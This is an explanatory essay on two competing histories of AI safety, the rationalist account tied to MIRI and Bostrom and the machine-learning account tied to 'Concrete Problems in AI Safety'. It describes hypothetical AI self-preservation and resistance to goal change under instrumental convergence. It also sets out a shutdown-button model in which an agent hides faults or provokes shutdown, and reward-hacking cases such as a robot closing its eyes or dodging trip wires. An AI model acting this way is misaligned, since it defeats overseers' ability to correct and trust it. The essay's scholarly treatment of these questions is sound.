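# Two accounts of how AI safety began, and how textbooks and courses tell them

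## What the two accounts claim, and what it means to found a field

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most such systems today are built with machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Some researchers came to the subject through worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. Others came to it through a more ordinary engineering problem, software that fails when conditions change. Introductions to the field differ on when it began, and their histories mostly give one of two accounts.

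The rationalist account dates AI safety from 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, set up the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It is named after the rationalist community around LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk that Yudkowsky opened in 2009. Its other central figure is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the argument that a machine far cleverer than people could end up destroying them. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) gives a full version of this account in three eras. The first, up to the turn of the millennium, was one of speculation. In the second, which ended with *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky and Bostrom began to reason more formally about machines as rational agents. The third, the modern era,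 has more money, more people and far more experiments. In this account, the field already existed before any of the work published in 2016.

The machine-learning account dates AI safety from June 2016, when six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of five practical research problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It traces the subject to existing machine-learning work on matters such as robustness, a system's ability to keep working on inputs that are unusual or chosen to fool it. It sets aside "extreme scenarios" about superintelligent agents, which it argues had led to speculative discussion that lacked precision. Olah (2016) was blunter in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on Google's research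 blog that described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". In this account, the Singularity Institute is at most part of the prehistory. Amodei and colleagues presented their paper as a review of past work and a list of open problems, without announcing a new field, and later readers turned the list into a starting point.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) combines the two accounts in two sentences, saying that the field "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky" and that the 2016 paper then "operationalized" their concerns. This reconciles the accounts only if the 2016 problems came out of the earlier worries, which a believer in the pure machine-learning account would deny.

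### How the definition picks the date

Some of the disagreement arises because "AI safety" is a broad term. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) distinguishes AI researchers who use "safety" to mean preventing accidents from those who use it to mean alignment with human values. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) documents sources that define the field broadly and then narrow it. Wikipedia's article, for instance, opens with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then names existential risk as the field's particular concern.

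When AI safety began depends on how it is defined. Burden et al. wrote a history of "AI existential safety", the prevention of risks morally comparable to human extinction or worse, and such a history almost has to begin with the people who first worked on extinction. Amodei and colleagues took "AI safety" as the public's name for reducing accident risk, which makes engineers the natural ancestors. Applied broadly, though, the accident definition puts the start before 2016. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, a chapter of an online handbook, includes Nancy Leveson's 1995 work on system safety, which treats safety as a property of a whole system and not of its parts. Leveson wrote five years before the Singularity Institute existed and long before anyone thought of machine learning as the main source of the danger.

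Alignment has the same problem. Burden et al. call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of some person, institution or humanity as a whole, which makes the choice of values part of the problem. Yudkowsky was writing about that choice by 2004. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the literature contains many definitions, not all of them compatible, and much current research uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". It describes robust systems as ones that continue to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances. Because these definitions are so similar, older robustness research can look like early alignment research, which gives the machine-learning account a longer history. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* objects to treating alignment as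 part of safety. It argues that meeting the builder's intent is a system requirement and safety is a separate property, so a system can do what its builders wanted and still hurt people.

### Four things that founding can mean

Even with the definition fixed, "founding" remains ambiguous. A founder might be the person who states the worry first, sets up an organisation devoted to it, writes a research agenda that outsiders can take up, or wins the acceptance of working AI researchers. The table lists the disputed events in order, with two older texts at the top, and marks the kind of founding that each could support. Most of the dates come from *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology.

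| Date | Event | Kind of founding |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener publishes "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" | Worry |
| 1965 | I. J. Good describes an "ultraintelligent machine" (in print 1966) | Worry |
| 27 July 2000 | Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute | Organisation |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford | Organisation, inside a university |
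| February 2009 | Yudkowsky opens LessWrong | None of the four; a community |
| 2012 | Faster hardware lets researchers scale up neural networks, and deep learning takes off | None of the four; new methods |
| 30 January 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI | None of the four |
| July–September 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears | None of the four; public attention |
| 2–5 January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, holds a conference on AI in Puerto Rico | Acceptance |
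| January 2015 | Open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI | Acceptance |
| 21 June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues post "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Agenda |

Sources differ on when the institute changed its name. Burden et al. give 2012, as does *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. According to MIRI's announcement (2013), Singularity University bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012, and the institute agreed then to drop "Singularity" from its name to avoid confusion between the two brands. It took the new name on 30 January 2013.

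The worry is much older than either account. Good wrote that people would never have to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, so long as it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Five years earlier the mathematician Wiener had raised the danger of handing control to machines. In 2016 the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe credited him with clearly stating the problem of deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. The worry appears even earlier in satire and fiction. In 1863 Samuel Butler imagined machines supplanting people. Burden et al. do not start the field with any of these writers because none of them had a formal framework or observations to work from. That is a reasonable line to draw, but it means that stating a worry is not enough to found a field, so Yudkowsky's claim has to rest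 on something else.

Yudkowsky's strongest claim to have founded the field is his role in founding MIRI. MIRI describes itself as the first organisation to work on the alignment of superhuman AI as a technical problem, and its staff page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, calls him "a founding researcher of the field of AI alignment". MIRI has an interest in saying so, but the chronologies list no earlier organisation. However, by MIRI's own history, its goal in 2000 was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky came to see alignment as a problem only sometime between 2000 and 2003. Until 2006 the official purpose on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", "Friendly" being Yudkowsky's term for a machine that acts benevolently towards humanity. So the institute was concerned with good behaviour from the beginning, but it meant to build the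 machine. Burden et al. find it unclear when it turned from building AI to guarding against the danger. If the test is being "devoted to the problem", the founding date is somewhere between 2000 and 2007, the year the official purpose changed.

The agenda is harder to date, because the date depends on who the outsiders are. Yudkowsky published "Creating Friendly AI", a long design for a benevolent machine, in 2001, but he has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. From 2013 MIRI concentrated on foundational mathematics, ran workshops for researchers from other backgrounds and paid for groups elsewhere to hold their own. Others took up this agenda, provided they could do that kind of mathematics. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues wrote for a much larger group. They chose problems "ready for experimentation today" and proposed experiments for each, so that machine-learning researchers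 could start with existing tools. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still treated their list, which drew on a survey of 170 papers, as a commonly cited taxonomy. On this test, 2013 is a defensible date for mathematicians and 2016 for machine-learning researchers.

Some working AI researchers accepted AI safety as a subject before the 2016 paper. Russell and Peter Norvig, who together wrote the standard university textbook on AI, signed the open letter of January 2015, as did celebrities such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Nate Soares later called the Puerto Rico conference the "turning point" at which top academics began to focus on AI risk. Soares took over MIRI that same year, and MIRI had helped to organise the conference, so he had reasons to remember it warmly, and the signatures are better evidence. Acceptance was not general, however. In September 2016 the AI researcher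 Oren Etzioni published his own survey to rebut the expert opinion that Bostrom had cited, under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat. Many researchers could agree by 2015 that making AI robust and beneficial was worth studying without agreeing that it might kill everyone.

The four tests date the worry to 1960 or earlier, the organisation to 2000 at the earliest, the agenda to 2013 or 2016, and acceptance to 2015. Two people can accept every row of the table and still name different founders if they choose different tests.

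### Kuhn on the history in textbooks

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave a reason to expect that people who write introductions will choose among these dates in a predictable way. Kuhn held that scientists in an established field share a paradigm, a stock of accepted problems, methods and standards by which they judge good work. Occasionally a revolution replaces one paradigm with another. In a chapter called "The Invisibility of Revolutions", he argued that textbooks make these revolutions hard to see afterwards.

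Kuhn argues that textbooks exist to teach the current paradigm, so someone has to rewrite them when the paradigm changes. The new edition doesn't need an accurate account of how the profession reached its present view, but it usually contains a little history, in an opening chapter or in passing references to heroes. The author includes only the parts of past work that look like contributions to today's problems. Textbooks, in Kuhn's words, "begin by truncating the scientist's sense of his discipline's history" and then supply a substitute. Students come away thinking that earlier scientists were working on the same questions they are.

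Kuhn's examples show how this happens without anyone lying. Newton credited Galileo with discovering that a constant force of gravity produces motion proportional to the square of the time. Galileo's theorem does take that form within Newton's theory, but Galileo hardly mentioned forces when he discussed falling bodies. Chemistry textbooks credit Robert Boyle with the definition of an element, but he was paraphrasing a traditional idea to argue that elements do not exist. Scientists also do this when writing about themselves. John Dalton left three incompatible accounts of how he reached his atomic theory. All three make him seem interested from early on in the chemical proportions he later explained, but his questions originally came from physics and meteorology.

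Applied to AI safety, the prediction is that an introduction's starting date depends on the methods it teaches. An introduction that teaches experiments on trained models should start in 2016 or treat everything earlier as background, and one that teaches arguments about superintelligent agents should start with Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Both should present any earlier figures they include as working on present-day problems, and there are signs of this in both accounts. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)* places Turing, Wiener, Good, Leveson and Bostrom in a single line leading to the 2016 paper, although Leveson's engineering and Good's speculation had little in common. MIRI's history describes the institute as turning to "alignment" between 2000 and 2003, and adds that the term came into use only more than a decade later.

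Kuhn was writing about mature sciences in which one paradigm has won, and he thought textbooks appear only after that happens. AI safety has at least two active groups with different methods, so his argument suggests two histories side by side rather than one official version. Later historians have weakened his picture of sudden ruptures in science, but the prediction depends only on what he observed about textbooks.

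A match between date and method would not prove that a history is wrong, either. People who teach machine-learning experiments may start in 2016 because such experiments, under the name of AI safety, began about then. Or their training may explain both the date and the method, since people tend to teach what they learned and remember the names they learned it from. Introductions that tell the combined account are weak evidence in any case, because a course that teaches both kinds of method could be expected to tell both histories. Mismatches would count against Kuhn, such as a course built entirely on machine-learning experiments that opens with the Singularity Institute, or one about superintelligence that opens with robustness research.

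## The account that begins with the Singularity Institute and LessWrong

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director of the Singularity Institute the year before, wrote a history of the worry about AI as people inside the institute understood it. He started with Samuel Butler and the robot stories of the 1920s and 1930s, but dwelt on I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1959 Good reasoned that a machine able to design better machines would cause an "explosion", which might lead to utopia or extermination. In 1970 he hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and proposed an association to do so. In 1982 he sketched a machine that would work out a theory of ethics from many examples of conduct that people call ethical.

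Nobody had founded such an association by 1980. Muehlhauser's earliest candidate is the Extropy Institute of 1991, a group of transhumanists, people who hope to overcome the limits of human biology with technology. Members of its mailing list discussed cryonics and mind uploading as well as AI, so "dedicated" describes it only loosely. It matters because Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson all took part in the list during the 1990s. Muehlhauser's other candidate is the Singularity Institute. He wrote that in May 2000 Yudkowsky and his co-founders discussed starting an organisation specialising in AI safety. That description fits the institute better in 2012 than in 2000, when it still planned to build advanced AI itself.

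LessWrong belongs in this history because of an argument Yudkowsky made in 2001. He thought humanity might get no second chance with a self-improving machine. If so, people can't rely on trial and error. They have to predict correctly in advance, which means they first have to stop making common errors of reasoning. Between 2006 and 2009 he blogged almost daily about probability, cognitive bias, decision-making and AI on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog to which Hanson also contributed, and those posts became the initial content of LessWrong. Some of the forum's work was directly relevant to AI. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts there on decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, led to a workshop and a mailing list, whose members developed new theories of how a machine ought to choose.

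Muehlhauser apologised for giving Yudkowsky more room than Hanson or Bostrom, explaining that he worked with Yudkowsky. He also acknowledged that Yudkowsky and his collaborators had published almost none of their technical work from 2005 to 2007, partly for fear of speeding up AI research, and that the institute had more peer-reviewed papers forthcoming in 2012 than it had published in the previous eleven years. He called "Creating Friendly AI" both brilliant and frustrating, and listed more than thirty earlier works that Yudkowsky could have cited in it. One was a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni on how to stop software agents from doing harm. As late as 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works to cite. The institute's claim to have been alone therefore depends partly on its founder not having read earlier work or not having thought it relevant.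 This does not contradict Muehlhauser's narrower claim that he knew of no earlier organisation that existed to work on the problem.

### Three eras and a missing paper

Burden et al., writing in 2023 for an academic book on existential risk, tell a similar story with less biography. They don't defend the speculation of the first era. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 that the "singularity", his word for runaway technological change, might cause human extinction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who was optimistic about it, dated it to 2045. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both men on "the visionary fringe" or beyond it, and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden et al. find his scepticism reasonable given what people knew at the time.

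In this account, the tools for reasoning about advanced machines changed after 2000, when Yudkowsky and Bostrom began to treat such a machine as an agent that maximises expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, weights the number by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. Researchers in mainstream AI were moving towards the same model. It let people ask what an agent with a given goal would do without guessing at its temperament. It also made the choice of goal the central problem, and in 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as an answer. The machine would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together, and only where those wishes agreed. He meant this as a design philosophy and left open how much agreement would be enough.

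Burden et al. identify four research programmes in the third era, which follows *Superintelligence*. In iterated amplification, people break a task into pieces small enough for a human to check, train a system on each piece and combine the results. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. Interpretability researchers study the inside of neural networks, the layered programs on which deep learning relies. Embedded agency, MIRI's own programme, is a mathematical study of agents that are part of the world they act on. Burden et al. doubt that it will produce useful results in time if deep learning leads fairly directly to superintelligence, so MIRI, which opens their formal era, plays a small part in the present one.

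Burden et al. never mention "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", either in their text or in their 82 notes. They come closest in a passage on benchmarks, which are standard tests. It describes *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 set of toy environments that test for unsafe exploration, gaming of the reward and harmful side effects. "Concrete Problems" had already listed all three in 2016. Burden et al. knew of its two lead authors, since they cite several later papers that Dario Amodei co-wrote and one by Chris Olah.

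Their account of the modern era explains the omission better than their subject does. They credit the growth of experimental work to *Superintelligence* and deep learning, so they did not need a research agenda from 2016 to explain it. Their subject may explain part of the omission, since they wrote a history of existential safety and Amodei and colleagues had set extreme scenarios aside. But they include *Safety Gym*, a benchmark in which a simulated robot avoids hazards as it moves, and remark that such tests are useful for self-driving cars. The omission is the weakest part of the chapter as a history of the field, because a reader would not learn that anyone had set out the safety problems of the third era for machine-learning researchers before *Gridworlds* tested for them.

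### From goals to danger

This account credits its early writers with the argument that a machine could be very dangerous even if no one made it hostile. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the standard academic version of the argument, which has two main premises.

He called one of them the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill doesn't settle what the ends should be. A brilliant planner could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks a machine with such a goal would be easier to build than one with human values, because the goal is much simpler.

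Bostrom gives several reasons why a very clever machine might still count sand or kill people, even though one might expect it to see that the first is pointless and the second is wrong. If David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, then learning a moral truth would not by itself change what the machine does. Even if Hume was wrong, a system might plan superbly but be unable to grasp moral truth. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except that he never minds pain due on a future Tuesday. That preference may be irrational, but it wouldn't make the man a bad planner.

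Bostrom admits some limits to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. His colleague Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. The thesis implies that a machine's intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but it doesn't show that the machines people actually build will have bad ones.

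The other premise is instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to share them. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had described them as "drives" in 2008, and Bostrom credited him while disliking the word, because it suggests an urge. People don't have a drive to fill in tax returns, he noted, though most find it useful to do so. His reasoning on each aim is short:

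- An agent that still exists tomorrow can do more for its goal tomorrow, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence.
- An agent whose goal changes will stop working towards the present one, so it has a reason to resist changes to its goal.
- Better reasoning, better technology and more resources usually raise the chance of success, so it has a reason to acquire them.

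Even a modest goal can lead an agent to seek more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make only 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still become more certain that it has succeeded by recounting them, retesting them and building more testing equipment. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent has no other goal to pursue. These tendencies have exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goal to win the trust of a trading partner, and one that faces equally powerful rivals may find expansion not worthwhile.

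Together, the premises imply that a capable system with a wrong goal, even a slightly wrong one, would have reasons to gather power and to stop people from correcting it. Burden et al. give the example of a system told to solve world hunger that kills people when they get hungry. A later MIRI paper describes a real and harmless case. In 2002 two researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, a method of trial and selection, to design an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits met the letter of the specification by using its own wiring as a radio aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. Bostrom adds that good behaviour during testing proves little. An agent that wants decimals of pi may cooperate with people while that yields more decimals, but would stop once destroying people yielded more.

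Burden et al. report the main objections that came after 2014. Early versions of the argument assumed that AI would leap ahead suddenly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that a new technology usually follows slightly worse versions of it. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that advanced AI might consist of many limited services with no single agent in charge. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, challenged instrumental convergence. He pointed out that most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, but passengers don't expect to fly with open windows because engineers don't choose designs at random. An AI's goals may not be chosen at random either. It is also unclear whether advanced AI must maximise expected utility, since people are intelligent and don't do so.

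Garfinkel's objection is the most serious, because he accepts Bostrom's theses but denies that we can learn much from them about real machines. Burden et al. reply that engineers could correct bad designs only if they had time to notice them, and that a system's ability to deceive might improve suddenly even if its other abilities did not. They conclude that the argument remains plausible, and cite a 2021 report in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Both estimates are far below the near-certainty that Yudkowsky now expresses, so a person can accept the early writers' argument without sharing their degree of alarm.

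### The shutdown button

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong (2015) asked whether anyone knew how to specify an agent that would let people switch it off if it went wrong. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. MIRI announced the paper on 18 October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014), twenty months before "Concrete Problems", and it appeared the following January among the workshop papers of a large academic AI conference in Texas.

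In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent gets utility from its ordinary work if they leave the button alone, and a reward for shutting down if they press it. The designers have to decide how big that reward should be.

Suppose the ordinary work is worth 10, and an honest agent faces a one-half chance that the programmers press the button. The agent could instead hide its faults, which lowers the value of its work to 9 and the chance of a press to one in ten. Or it could misbehave on purpose, which also lowers the value to 9 but raises the chance of a press to nine in ten. With no reward for shutting down, honesty has an expected utility of 5 (half of 10) and hiding faults has 8.1 (nine-tenths of 9). The table shows what happens as the reward grows.

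| Reward for shutting down | Behave honestly | Hide faults | Provoke a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The agent does best by deceiving the programmers into leaving it running if the reward is too small, and by alarming them into switching it off if the reward is too large. A powerful agent might do real harm to alarm them. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. With these numbers, any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 keeps the agent honest, but only because manipulation carries a penalty. As that penalty shrinks towards zero, the safe range narrows to exactly 10.

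A fixed reward of 10 also stops working when the agent's prospects change. If good luck raises the value of its ordinary work to 30, honesty gives 20 and hiding faults gives 27.1, so the designers need a reward that adjusts itself. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) had imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against humanity, and a machine with an incentive to seize the detonator. He proposed making the machine indifferent to whether the person used it. Soares and colleagues built a version of this into their model. If someone presses the shutdown button, the agent receives the shutdown reward, plus the value it would have expected without a press, minus the value it expected from shutting down. The agent then expects the same value whether or not the button is pressed, so it has no incentive to make a press more or less likely.

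This removes the simple kind of manipulation but introduces a stranger one, because the agent now chooses as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it is waiting for a coin toss that gives it a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected utility if the button isn't pressed is 10. The compensation for a press equals that amount, so the agent gets 10 either way and prefers to build the arm. With higher stakes, the same reasoning would lead it to take wild gambles and have itself switched off whenever they failed.

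The adjusted reward fails in another way. If the agent writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery stop when somebody presses the button, because the compensation makes up for any loss it would suffer in the shutdown case.

Burden et al. summarise the paper as showing that no utility for shutdown is free of bad consequences, which slightly overstates the result. In the simplest version of the model, a reward of 10 works. The authors show that two ways of setting the reward fail, but they say only that it "seems possible" that no simple combination of the two utility functions would succeed. They also suggest that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

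The result has lasted better than much of the early work. The Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley has since restated the problem as three conditions. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. He considers this more an engineering problem than a philosophical one, but urges philosophers to work on it. On priority, the paper is good evidence that people at MIRI and Oxford had a precise technical problem, with theorems, before 2016. They were still far from working systems, however. They ran no experiments, and Soares and colleagues thought it quite likely that the eventual framework would look nothing like theirs.

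### The debate over *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book introduced these arguments to people who had never heard of the extropians. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates said in January 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence and did not understand why some people were not. Burden et al. name both men, neither of whom was an AI researcher, as admirers of the book.

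Several people who built AI systems for a living were unimpressed. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people were confusing real progress on narrow tasks with progress towards a machine with a will of its own. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known version of the objection, saying he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni's survey the following year, which challenged Bostrom's use of expert opinion, was part of the same dispute.

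Much of this disagreement was about timing. Ng did not deny that a planet could become overcrowded, and Bostrom did not predict in either of his theses when a superintelligence would arrive. They differed on whether anyone could do useful work so far ahead. Soares and colleagues argued that researchers should understand how to keep a system correctable before they build one able to resist or deceive them. Ng's position was stronger if nobody could know what such a system would be like, because research done too early might solve the wrong problem. The critics' objection about malevolence did not apply to Bostrom, whose agent has no ill will and who spends the opening pages of the 2012 paper warning readers not to imagine machines with human passions.

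People who hold this account treat the debate as the turning point because of what followed. Burden et al. write that *Superintelligence* and the rise of deep learning together drew talent and money into the subject. Musk provides at least one visible link between the publicity and the money. In January 2015, five months after praising the book, he gave 10 million dollars to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, which the institute distributed through a grant competition. But he had spoken publicly about the danger of AI before the book came out, so it may have confirmed a view he already held.

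Burden et al. claim only that the publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding. The rival explanation is deep learning, which began its rise in 2012, two years before the book, and gave researchers capable systems to run safety experiments on. If interest had followed from capability alone, the field would still have grown at about the same time. Telling the two causes apart would take evidence about particular people, such as why they changed subject and what they had read, and Burden et al. offer none. Their claim that the book widened the audience is better supported, since the objections of Brooks and Ng show that the question had reached people who would previously have ignored it.

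### The account in 2025

Later writers tell the story more briefly and with fewer doubts. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) states that Bostrom first framed alignment as a major risk in 2014, that Yudkowsky and MIRI then stressed the danger of harmful sub-goals, and that the subject moved from philosophical speculation to rigorous research in the mid-2010s. This order is wrong, since Bostrom's 2012 paper cites work by Omohundro and Yudkowsky from 2008, and "Creating Friendly AI" dates from 2001. Bostrom's 2014 book, the most famous in the field, has displaced the earlier work he drew on. Critics who dislike the field's origins often accept this history too, and use it to attack the field.

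*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* links individual technical problems to the early writers. It connects negative side effects with Bostrom's paperclip maker, reward hacking (scoring well on an objective in a way that defeats its purpose) with Yudkowsky's stories of deceptive machines, and scalable oversight (supervising systems that people cannot easily check) with the control of a superintelligence. The resemblances are real, but they do not show that anyone took the problems from those writers. The paper also presents Yudkowsky as one of the field's originators and describes him by his present view that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. Burden et al. find that in the Singularity Institute's early years he seemed to think a superintelligence could be controlled if its makers could make it Friendly.

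## The account that begins with the 2016 paper and machine learning

The machine-learning account doesn't depend on arguments about superintelligence. In its strongest form, it says that for more than a decade before 2016, statisticians and machine-learning researchers had been studying programs that fail when conditions change or that break things while they learn. They defined these failures mathematically and measured them on working programs, but they had no common name for the work and no list of open problems that covered all of it. Amodei and colleagues supplied both in June 2016. On this view, the Singularity Institute raised a concern and later proved some theorems, but most of the experimental research now called AI safety grew out of the work of engineers.

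At least one of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) came from the engineers' own work. Some of its six authors had trained speech recognisers on clean recordings and seen them make confident mistakes on noisy ones.

### What counts as an accident

An accident here means unintended harm from poor design. The designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but may choose the wrong objective function (the formula whose value the system is trained to maximize), be careless about how the system learns, or make some other mistake in building it.

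This definition covers only unintended harm, so it excludes a criminal's use of an AI system to attack people. The paper puts such attacks under "abuse", which it lists with privacy, fairness and security as related subjects. The definition includes harm of any scale, from a broken vase to an overloaded power grid. Amodei and colleagues thought small accidents were worth preventing partly because a series of them could make the public lose trust in automated systems. They found the risk of larger accidents harder to gauge.

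"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective, so the system does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. A designer may know the right objective, or at least recognise good work on seeing it, but checking the system's work may take too much time or money to do often. Or the objective may be right and the system may still do harm because it is learning from too little data or from badly chosen data. More data can help a system that has learned from too little, but it only makes a system with the wrong objective better at pursuing it.

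Most of the examples in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" involve reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. The paper predicted that accidents would matter more as reinforcement learning improved, programs moved into more complicated surroundings and people gave them direct control of machinery.

### Five problems and one cleaning robot

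Amodei and colleagues illustrate all five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

Suppose a robot's reward depends only on moving a box across the room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will knock it over whenever that is even slightly faster. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage. This is the problem of negative side effects. Penalising any change to the room would also make the robot resist changes that people make. It works better to penalise differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had stood still, although a robot holding up a heavy box could cause harm by standing still.

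Another remedy is to penalise the robot for having too much influence. An existing measure of influence, called empowerment, captures how precisely an agent's choices control what happens next. Amodei and colleagues show why this measure would not work without changes. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes adds at most one bit of empowerment, because the robot can only press it or not. A penalty on empowerment could even give the robot a reason to smash a vase now, since that removes the option of smashing it later.

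Reward hacking occurs when the robot finds an easy way to earn reward without doing the job the designer intended. If the designer rewards it for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If the designer rewards it for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If the designer rewards it for using bleach, because robots that use more bleach usually leave a cleaner office, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach example is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

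Amodei and colleagues argue that the same causes of these failures recur across very different systems, so careless designers are not the whole explanation. A robot knows the state of the office only through its sensors, for example, so a reward based on what it sees always gives it the option of changing what it sees. They also point out that simple fixes have limits. Capping the reward stops the robot from gambling on an enormous one, but it can still earn reward by closing its eyes. Designers could plant a "trip wire", a deliberate flaw that they watch, and stop the robot if it exploits the flaw, but a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trip wire, avoid it and cheat somewhere else.

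The problem of scalable oversight arises when an objective takes too much time or effort to check often. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep any dropped phone. It could catch its mistakes by asking the staff whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every object. The designer wants the office to satisfy a person who has spent a few hours inspecting it, but training needs a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

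Amodei and colleagues propose to address this with semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward on only a small share of its attempts but the researchers judge it on all of them. To do well, it has to work out which easily observed signs predict the true reward. A system that uses a user's pleased reaction as one of these signs has a reason not to hide a mess under the rug, because doing so would make the reaction a less reliable guide. As a small first experiment, they suggest having a program learn to balance a pole on a moving cart while the researchers reveal the reward on a random 10 per cent of attempts. The test is whether it learns nearly as quickly as it would if it saw the reward every time. They suggest moving on to Atari games, and then to tasks in which a person gives the rewards directly.

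The last two problems occur while the robot is learning. To improve, it has to try things whose results it can't predict. It can safely experiment with mopping strokes, but it shouldn't put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers often deal with this problem, called safe exploration, by programming in a rule, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. Such rules work when the engineers know every danger in advance, which is unlikely for a program that runs a power grid. The robot could practise in simulation or begin by copying an expert. It could also ask a person before doing anything risky, but it might ask too often, or need to move too fast, for anyone to keep up.

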